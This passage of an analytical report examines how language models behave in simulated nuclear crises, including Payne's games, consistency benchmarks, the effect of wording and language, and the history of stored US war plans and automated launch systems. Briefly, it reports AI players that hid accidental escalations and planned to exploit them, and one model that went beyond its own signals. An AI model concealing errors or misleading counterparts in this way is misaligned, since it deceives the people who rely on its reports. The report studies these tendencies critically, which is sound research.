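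"Tactical use" is a slightly misleading label for these counts because it covers every option from 450 upwards, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. A player that skipped the smaller strikes and went straight to threatening cities would still count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made a strategic threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the number of games with an actual strike could be a little below 20.

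### Accidents that the program caused

Accidents, in which the program replaced an action after a player had chosen it, occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 percent). Two accounts wrongly attribute them to the models. New Scientist, quoted in Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes*, wrote that the models "made mistakes in the fog of war". Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, claims more strongly that the AIs chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

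The simulation's settings largely explain why 86 percent of games had at least one accident. Payne's deterrence count includes 268 nuclear-level actions, or about 13 per game. If each action had a 15 percent chance of an accident, about 88 percent of games would have at least one. With a 10 percent chance, about 75 percent would.

Two of the three strategic wars were also accidents. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in the first-strike scenario and several tactical strikes (725) in the regime scenario, and the program raised both to strategic war. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic war, on turn 4 of a first-strike game. GPT-5.2's two accidents account for all of its 14 percent in the table. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this way of counting. Some of the tactical strikes could be accidents too, because moving nuclear weapons forward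 (175) is three rungs below a tactical strike and a single accident could raise a choice that far.

Payne's text makes the misreading easier. He explains the accidents clearly, but several of his footnotes still state that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic war. He also presents the regime game as an example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But on the final turn GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose several tactical strikes, so its signal was honest. The program caused the gap between signal and action. In the first-strike game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a more extreme threat. The forecast looks much worse when compared with the war that the program substituted.

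The players' handling of accidents is a finding about the models. The prompt invited them to consider revealing that an escalation was unintended, but none did, and some planned to exploit the impression it had made. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne calls an error of attribution. But the opponents had little basis for concluding otherwise, since no player admitted to an accident and Claude often went further than it had signaled on purpose.

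### What the score rewards

Territory determines who is winning. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gains territory roughly in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points ends the game. Fighting reduces both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities don't affect the score. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose strategic war on the same turn, so a player can win by attacking the enemy's capital if the enemy doesn't also choose strategic war that turn. All 21 games had a winner, whereas the WOPR concluded that nuclear war has none.

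One rule gives an extra reason to use a tactical weapon, because one strike lets later threats gain more territory. Until either side has acted at 450 or higher, a threat against cities (850) counts only as much as a threat against military forces (350). Payne wanted threats to count only after someone had shown a willingness to act. If the opponent is fighting a major conventional battle (80), a threat against cities gives a gap of 270 points before any nuclear use and 770 afterwards, so it gains almost three times as much territory.

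The players could not see the values, but they could see how territory changed. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric" when it ordered its tactical strikes. Conceding lost territory and earned nothing. The prompts added further penalties, such as a cascade of defections if a player backed down in the alliance scenario. The unused concessions may show a real reluctance to give way, but a player that simply understood the game would also have avoided them.

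The score did not force the models to escalate, since GPT-5.2 held back through four losing games under the same rules, but it does weaken the conclusion that they lack a nuclear taboo. Payne offers two explanations for the frequent nuclear use. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or the human taboo may only seem strong because no leader since 1945 has faced enough pressure to break it. A simpler possibility is that the models used nuclear weapons because doing so helped them win the game. Running the same scenarios with a heavy penalty for casualties would help distinguish these explanations.

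### What 21 games can support

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. The ranking of the models by nuclear use is especially uncertain, since Claude and GPT-5.2 differ by three cases out of 14. GPT-5.2's change in the deadline games is better supported. If its six wins had been spread randomly among its twelve games against rivals, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. So chance is an unlikely explanation, although this test doesn't separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of a frightening prompt.

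Other conclusions rest on single games. Payne argues that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible, citing Claude's game against itself, which reached nuclear use quickly and ended on turn 7. But the players in GPT-5.2's game against itself also rated each other as credible, and that game lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. Payne reports comeback victories in 8 of 21 games in one place and in 12 games, or 35 percent, in another, although 12 would be 57 percent of 21.

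One of his two main claims for the method is that it makes the reasoning behind a decision visible, because the model has to write its assessment and forecast before it acts. The players produced about 780,000 words this way. Writing the reasons first rules out the simplest kind of rationalisation, in which a model picks an action and then invents a justification. But this order does not prove that the reasons determined the action. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games it had assessed as losing, which suggests that sometimes they did not. An experimenter could test this by altering the forecast before the decision step and seeing whether the action changed.

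The other claim is that language models could help to explore crises and test theories of deterrence, because they could play thousands of games, far more than people could. Payne says researchers must first calibrate the models against what is known about human reasoning. His study has only begun this calibration, since he compares the models' reasoning with theories and historical cases but had no people play the same scenarios. Human players given the same prompt, escalation ladder and score might also have used tactical weapons in most games. Different wording or newer models might also change the result.

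## How far the outcomes change with wording, setting and model

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 64 percent of its chances in Payne's crisis games. In a later set of multiple-choice nuclear scenarios, the same model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. In a short board game about a fictional resource called oranium, it launched nuclear weapons in at least 93 percent of runs. Reading about only one of these tests could leave someone confident in a mistaken view of how GPT-5.2 behaves.

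A language model's answer can change for four reasons. The first is random sampling. The model picks each word from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely words. The second is a change in wording that leaves the scenario the same, such as a synonym or a different order of options. The third is a relevant change to the scenario, such as Red gaining new weapons. The fourth is the developer replacing the model with a new version.

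A planner can learn something about the crisis only from a relevant change of scenario. The other three kinds of variation come from the tool, but the planner still has to measure them to know how large a difference must be to mean anything. In an invented example, Red uses nuclear weapons in 20 percent of runs when Blue's ships stay near its coast and in 10 percent when they leave. With 30 runs of each, that is six cases against three, which could easily be chance. With 400 runs of each, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if rewording the prompt can move the rate by 15 points, more runs of the same prompt won't help, and the planner has to repeat the comparison with many wordings.

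### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeat their own answers. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation. The team inserted different countries and extra sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

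The five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt:

| Model | All five answers agree | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
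| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The options appeared in a new random order each time, so the order could explain some of the disagreement. It probably explains only a small part, because the models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 percent of the time.

Five runs can also miss an unstable answer. If a model gives a nuclear answer one time in five, all five runs will be non-nuclear about a third of the time, so the 24 percent understates how many prompts could produce both kinds of answer. For DeepSeek, 78 percent of the nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones, so an officer who received a nuclear answer could often have got a milder one by asking again. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

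The spread of answers depends on the temperature, which the operator sets and which has nothing to do with Red. The spread is therefore not a realistic forecast of what Red might do, even though real leaders are unpredictable too.

### Advice in free text

An officer who consults a language model may well ask for written advice instead of a choice from a list. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president in a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since superseded.

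Each model answered the same prompt 20 times, and a program scored how much each pair of answers differed in meaning, with 0 for identical texts. In a calibration test, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. Shrivastava and colleagues took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference, and all five models produced answers that differed in substance. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. Both began with the United Nations, but one then withdrew a damaged destroyer and sent no more personnel, while the other spent $200 million on automated defences and let crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

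At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but its answers still vary with the wording. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran each at zero. The answers differed more than texts with the same meaning should, and for most models they differed about as much as repeated answers to one prompt at a temperature of 0.2. A zero temperature can hide this variation, because an officer who repeats a question in the same words gets the same advice, while a colleague who phrases it differently may get something else.

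According to the paper's abstract, rewording can cause more inconsistency than sampling for most of the models. This is a slight overstatement, because in the detailed results, sampling at the default temperature of 1.0 caused more inconsistency than rewording in every model compared. Newer models have since given unstable answers on the nuclear benchmark, but it did not include rewordings of the same scenario.

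### The same game in Japanese

Translation should not change a decision if every fact stays the same. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. The models advised Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of its contest with Beta over oranium. A launch would win the game at once with no risk of retaliation. Alpha was losing, level or already certain to win. The table gives the percentage of runs in which six of the models launched, with English first and Japanese second:

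| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 / 97 | 88 / 97 | 79 / 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

The other three models, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched at least 83 percent of the time in every scenario and language. Translation did not always reduce launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53 percent of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

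A second experiment varied the language Claude Sonnet was told to reason in, using the scenario where Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, so a bad translation of the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Without any instruction about language, Sonnet had launched in 40 percent of English runs. Telling it to reason in English more than doubled that rate, even though the instruction contained no information about the game.

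Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects more of the memory of atomic bombing, and that a model draws on this when it reasons in Japanese. Sonnet's Japanese answers often mentioned moral costs that were not in the prompt, but so did its French ones. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The explanation is plausible, but Touchent could not inspect the training data, and the model may have produced the moral words and the decision together without one causing the other.

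The game is also very different from a nuclear crisis, because Beta cannot strike back and the prompt says Alpha's leaders expect to win. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to how these models would behave against a nuclear-armed opponent. They are better evidence that a model's answer can depend on features of the prompt that a planner would not think to check.

### Prompts that reduce escalation

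If wording has so much influence, a user can try to choose wording that makes a model more careful. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried this in Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to be harder to control because it had less safety training than larger models. Each version of the game ran ten times from a peaceful start:

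| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt lowered the score by only 8 percent. The instructions may have worked better because they made the model write private thoughts on the subject before it acted. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions. The unmodified game had about six across all ten runs, judging by the reported average of 0.08 per nation per run.

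Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users can easily control escalation. This is useful for an office that wants a cautious assistant. But if adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 can more than halve the escalation score, a careless or hawkish addition might raise it just as easily. The game also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so it can't show whether the extra restraint was wise.

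Telling the model to look for ways to de-escalate is riskier when it plays Red. Red will probably back down more, and the user may then conclude that Blue can safely push harder. Wolfe's simulated Russia had a similar defect, a built-in penalty for escalation.

### Changes that ought to matter

In League and Dawson's game, Red and Blue first set their own agendas in a crisis over their disputed border. They avoided war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third case, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

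League and Dawson offer this as an alternative to a theory from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who attribute escalation to training text with a lot of coercion and deterrence theory and much less about de-escalation. If the training text were the whole explanation, the first two cases should also have escalated. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each case only a few times and cannot settle the matter. Both explanations could also be true, because a model could have learned from its training text that a state with a fixed objective uses force to achieve it.

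A planner can conclude from this result only that the crisis becomes much more dangerous if Red is determined to settle the dispute. The result is not evidence of whether the real Red is that determined. The objective also has to match what a government would want. "Resolve the dispute on your terms" leaves out the survival of Red's own cities, which any real leader would care about.

Players in their game also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. Other tests suggest that a fixed list can affect the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear benchmark's prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not allow. Most of the escalation and other alternatives were closer to the listed options,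 often combining two or adding a condition.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a larger test, with four models and 320 games. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games. The rate rose to 81.3 percent with more countries and to 100 percent when the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods. It fell to 42.5 percent when they could communicate. The effect of a known end fits the backward induction described earlier.

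These changes moved the four models in the same direction, but from different starting rates of war. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 percent of its games, or about 77 of 80, so it avoided war in at most three of its 20 games with communication. The other three models avoided war in more than 70 percent of their games with communication. A planner could treat "communication reduces the risk of war" as a hypothesis worth checking, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the model.

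A model can also fail by ignoring changes that matter. In Touchent's English runs, GPT-5.2 launched every time, whether Alpha needed a launch to win or had already won. Because its answer never changed, it would not help a planner compare the three situations. Claude Opus launched in 90 percent of runs when Alpha was losing and never in the other two situations. Haiku's pattern is harder to explain, since it launched more often when the sides were level than when Alpha was about to lose.

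### Which country the model advises

It is often unclear whether a changed detail should affect a model's advice. In otherwise identical scenarios from the nuclear benchmark, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of escalation answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because Pakistan's declared posture threatens early nuclear use against a conventional attack. In the "None of the above" test, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model may also be repeating a country's reputation in the news, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations with their design.

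Some prompts also included sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. A threat to survival is relevant to the decision, but the reminder about a nuclear strike is closer to irrelevant wording, since nuclear use was already on the list of options. Because the sentences always appeared together, it is unclear which one caused the increase.

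An earlier benchmark from the same two organisations found almost the opposite ranking of countries. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 66,473 questions based on 400 scenarios to seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. When the choice was between using force and not using it, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None of the seven did so for China, Russia or India. CSIS later ran the benchmark on a DeepSeek model (*Hawkish AI?*). CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models compared gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France.

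The United States therefore went from receiving some of the most aggressive advice to receiving the fewest nuclear recommendations. The models may have changed, or they may treat nuclear weapons differently from ordinary force. The two benchmarks share no model versions and use different questions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

The 2025 benchmark also showed that the list of options can strongly affect the outcome. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to avoid it. When the list also included a threat of force, Gemini mostly chose the threat. A game designer who leaves out threats could therefore mistake Gemini's tendency to choose the middle option for a tendency to choose war.

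### Comparisons with human experts

Unlike the tests described so far, an older study compared the models with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same war game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to plan a response.

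Across 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the statistical test found no significant difference. An earlier version of the study, by Lamparth and colleagues, had 107 experts and did not include GPT-4o. It reported 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4, so accounts of the study give different figures.

The experts and all three models changed their responses depending on whether China sought to escalate or keep the status quo, but the models differed from the experts on several specific actions. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to choose "Hold fire unless fired upon", and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets without firing automatically. GPT-3.5 matched the experts more often than the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did, but it was also more likely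 than either to fire at Chinese vessels.

The simulated teams were a poor substitute for real ones. A single model wrote the whole discussion, and its characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions, although the character of decision-makers should matter a great deal. Having the model write a discussion before choosing generally led to more aggressive choices than asking for a decision directly, even though the way researchers obtain an answer should not affect it.

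Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to write better discussions, and the two newer models did write better ones than GPT-3.5. It is still unknown whether current models respond to a leader's personality. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with people in four geopolitical simulations under identical prompts. The human players were business students, however, so it does not update the comparison with national security experts. The nuclear benchmark has no human answers, partly because experts can disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would need many of them.

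### When the model changes

Switching models can change the advice as much as a different crisis would. When the sides were level in Touchent's English game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none, although the same company makes both. In the 2025 benchmark, the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one when threats were also an option. In the nuclear benchmark, escalation answers differed significantly between the two models in 27 of the 28 pairs. The share of nuclear threats and uses ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both of which come from Chinese developers.

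A model's restraint on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model in the nuclear benchmark, but refused to cooperate on arms control in 69 percent of its answers. A buyer who tested Gemini only on crisis questions would not see those refusals.

There is little evidence on models released since mid-2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an informal test in which a leader can save 1,000 of his own civilians only by destroying an enemy missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never ordered the strike in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but ordered it 13 times when they were French, 21 times when they came from a fictional country and 27 times when they were Chinese. Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern, and in Haiku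 5.5 it was weaker.

When Sonnet 5.5 played the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but when it played China, it never struck the United States. The samples are small and nobody has independently repeated the test. If the same thing happened in a crisis simulation with Sonnet 5.5 on both sides, an American planner would see China hold back every time and might mistakenly credit American deterrence.

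## Turning simulated outcomes into options stored for a crisis

A planner who asks a language model for advice may get a different answer from the next version of the model. Storing the advice preserves one answer, along with any errors that came from the model, the prompt or the intelligence available at the time.

### From a simulated war to an entry on file

Planners describe each situation they want to prepare for as a set of features, such as Red's alert level, whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon, and whether Blue's leaders can still reach their forces. They simulate Blue's options in each situation, rank the results and store the option with the best result under that description. In a crisis, officers describe events using the same features and look up the entry that fits best.

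The ranking can hide a lot. In this invented example, Blue has simulated two options 100 times each:

| Option | Result in 95 runs | Result in 5 runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | −5 | −300 | −19.75 |
| Blockade | −25 | −25 | −25 |

The strike has the better average, so the program stores "limited strike". A president who saw only those words would not learn that one in twenty strike runs ended in disaster, while no blockade runs did. The blockade becomes the better option once the strike's chance of disaster passes about 6.8 percent, and an estimate from 100 runs can easily be two percentage points off. An entry that included this threshold would be more useful, because advisers could compare the threshold with the latest intelligence.

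Stored results can reach a leader as a menu of prepared options, a recommendation of one option, or an automatic rule that carries out an option when certain conditions hold, unless somebody intervenes. In *WarGames*, McKittrick's relay turns the WOPR's recommendations into something close to an automatic rule. A president who notices that the planners misjudged the situation can pick another option from a menu, but has to stop an automatic rule before it carries out an option based on their mistake.

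Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, was probably the nearest thing to an automatic rule in a real arsenal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe it as semi-autonomous. Once someone had switched it on, its sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the link to the leadership was down, the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

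That officer could presumably still refuse, although outsiders don't know what his orders were. People use the name Dead Hand for designs with and without a human officer, which may partly explain why Hines's witnesses disagreed about whether it entered service. In the version that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, an accidental explosion during a communications failure would have met the same conditions as an American attack.

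### The first American war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the American plan for nuclear war from 1960 until the Pentagon renamed it in the 2000s. It grew out of a special study that President Eisenhower requested from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret government body that examined how a nuclear war might go, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*. A briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) describes a study in which the subcommittee's staff compared retaliation against mainly military targets, mainly cities and industry, and a mix of the two. The staff judged these options by how well they would deter an attack, though a president choosing among them after deterrence had failed might have ranked them differently.

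The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes it as essentially a massive nuclear strike. Its 16 options differed mainly in how much time American forces had to get ready. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports from declassified histories that option 1 launched the forces on alert at once, while option 16 assumed 28 hours to launch everything. Commanders could exempt particular countries from the first attack or recall bombers, but they had no small strike prepared for a limited purpose.

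The plan had 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, it would have sent three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which a 20-kiloton bomb devastated in 1945. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific objected to this level of destruction. They wanted the planners to count damage from fire and radiation as well as blast, which would have let the planners assign fewer weapons to each target.

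In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen questioned whether the stored plan, SIOP-62, suited the situation. The plan had been in force for only five months, but his memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), points out that planners had finished it well before the crisis and that its two central ideas might not fit. A summary of the memorandum describes his possible substitute for the opening attack, a small surprise strike on the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. This strike would have been less destructive, but a president might have found it more tempting.

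### More options, with limits

The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to be able to attack Soviet forces while sparing cities. The Joint Chiefs therefore asked for five options:

| Option | When the United States would use it | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| I | Before an expected attack | Nuclear forces |
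| II | Before an expected attack | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| III | After warning of an attack under way | Nuclear forces |
| IV | After warning of an attack under way | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| V | After warning of an attack under way | All of these, plus military, industrial and government targets in cities |

Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes the work this required. The planners started with about 12,000 installations, picked out the strategically important ones, and used computers to group neighbouring targets and choose aim points. They then matched a bomber or missile to each aim point, planned a route past the defences and estimated its chance of getting through. If the chance was too low, they changed the route or tried a different weapon.

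The plan included 1,712 aircraft, and a single aircraft could have different targets under different options. A computer also checked the arrival times so that the weapons would not destroy one another. This planning took about eight months, so nobody could have improvised a large strike of this kind during a crisis.

Combining the options with other choices, such as leaving out China, gave up to 4,000 possible courses of action. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that anyone would ever use option III, and planners assigned forces to it last. Option V had priority when the options competed for weapons. The planners could not keep fallout in friendly and neutral countries within the Joint Chiefs' limits under every condition, even after they reduced the size of some weapons and raised the height of the explosions.

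A more basic problem was that a selective strike needs working communications, and Strategic Air Command expected an attack to damage or destroy them. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the planning staff's former deputy director, preferred to trust commanders in the field to do their best with what they had. A president who chose option I might therefore have had no reliable way to hold back the forces assigned to option V.

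The planners had intended to test SIOP-62 thoroughly. In December 1960, General Thomas Power, who ran the planning staff, ordered one game between opposing teams of officers and another on a computer. The following August, he learned that the Navy had run its own game of the plan with civilian organisations. Power feared they had seen too much about the weaknesses of American forces, so he stopped his staff's team games and had the material destroyed.

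The computer study that survived was much narrower than the original plan. It examined how losses before launch would affect American forces with a third or half on alert. It found, unsurprisingly, that enemy attack caused the most losses and that a higher alert allowed more weapons to reach their targets. It did not test whether the Soviet Union would respond to restraint with restraint, though that possibility was McNamara's main reason for wanting options. Strategic Air Command acknowledged in its history that nobody knew whether Soviet leaders would accept that reasoning.

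The Joint Staff later wrote a hypothetical Soviet attack plan, the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan, to play against the SIOP. Such a game can show whether enough American weapons would survive the attack that American officers expect. The Red plan is still based on an American estimate of Soviet intentions, so it has the same weaknesses as any adversary model.

Demand for smaller options continued after SIOP-63. A Joint Staff review from June 1964, published by the National Security Archive (2018), still required 95 percent damage to the highest-priority nuclear targets. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, because he thought limited nuclear war was possible or at least a useful threat. According to Burr, these options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. After the Cold War, planners put more effort into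 adaptive planning, which means building or changing a strike at short notice when no stored option fits. This reduces the need to predict every crisis, but planners must do some of the work during the crisis itself.

### Too many possible crises

Four thousand courses of action are few compared with the number of possible crises, which multiplies with each feature used to describe them. If planners describe a crisis by 12 features with four possible values each, there are 4^12, or 16,777,216, possible situations. Simulating 10,000 of them would cover about 0.06 percent.

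Coverage could be much better than this in practice, because many combinations are impossible, others call for the same response, and planners would simulate the most likely ones first. If their 10,000 cases had a 60 percent chance of including the next crisis, 60 percent would be the more useful measure of coverage. But planners choose those cases based on what they expect, so a crisis that surprises them is also likely to be missing from the file.

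Officers could use the closest entry when none matches exactly. If the 10,000 cases were scattered at random, a new crisis would differ from its closest match in at least three of the 12 features about 69 percent of the time. Differences in the season or the number of ships in port may be harmless, but the stored answer could be disastrous if the two cases differ in whether Red's leaders still control their forces.

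More computing power helps up to a point. If each situation needs 500 one-second runs, a single processor would take about 266 years to simulate them all, while 10,000 processors would take about ten days. With four more features, the 10,000 processors would take nearly seven years. More computing power also can't account for a feature that planners left out, as American planners would have left out the tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba.

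### Looking up the wrong answer

A complete file would still be dangerous if officers misread the crisis. If they judge each of the 12 features correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get all 12 right only 28 percent of the time. Some errors would not change which response they look up, but mistaking a false alarm for an attack would. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and a program that treated the report as accurate would have looked up the response to a real attack.

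SIOP-63's first two options were for preemption, which the plan defined as a launch in response to "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack. That condition would have been especially hard to recognize in a crisis, because intelligence about another government's intentions is seldom unequivocal. Somebody would have had to decide when the evidence was good enough. The National Security Archive notes that a preemptive strike based on a false warning would be both aggressive and catastrophic.

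Stored answers also go out of date. The American planning staff kept updating parts of SIOP-62 while it was in force, as forces and intelligence changed. A later history by the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff covers four versions of the plan between January 1975 and September 1978. Planners can get new weapon counts from the services that own the weapons, but changes in Red's thinking are harder to detect. If Red's leaders become more frightened after a failed coup, the simulated chance of escalation could be wrong even if every missile location on file is still correct.

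### When the other side has plans too

Red can exploit a stored answer if it learns the contents, just as it can with an adversary model. Secrecy helps protect war plans from this, but it also makes mistakes in them harder to find. After the Navy's game of SIOP-62, the Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from games of current plans. This reduced the risk of a leak, but it also excluded people who had less reason to defend the plan.

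An opponent that finds a weakness may also feel pressure to use it before it disappears. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which some groups could use a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

Two plans that look sensible separately can also push both sides towards war when combined. In an invented example, there are five alert levels, and forces at level 5 will launch at the first warning. Red and Blue each have a stored rule to stay one level above the other. Red moves from level 1 to level 2 for an exercise, so Blue moves to 3, Red to 4 and Blue to 5. If Blue's planners had tested their rule only against a Red that stayed at level 2, their simulation would have ended safely at level 3. If both rules had been to match the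 other side's level, both sides would have stopped at level 2.

Real plans had some of this structure, because both superpowers prepared to preempt. Each government could have seen the other's preparations as the warning its own plan required. Planners can look for such loops by simulating the two plans against each other, but they have only an estimate of the enemy's plan.

Automatic rules leave the least time to notice a loop. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes.

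### Why governments prepare anyway

A leader without prepared options could have fewer choices. McNamara could offer the president a strike that avoided cities only because planners had spent months building one. Planning in peacetime also gives critics time to object. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, questioned SIOP-62's damage requirements before the plan took effect, and a ten-minute briefing during an attack would have left no time for such questions.

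Some analysts think faster weapons require more automation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who argue that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI so that a surprise attack cannot prevent retaliation. This system would address a real weakness if an attack could cut leaders off from their forces, but it would also act on false warnings unless someone had time to stop it.

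Another argument is that a government may benefit from giving up some control. Carrying out a nuclear threat could be suicidal, so an opponent may doubt that a leader would do it. A machine that launches automatically does so regardless of the consequences, unless its programmers make it account for them. In theory, this makes the threat more believable.

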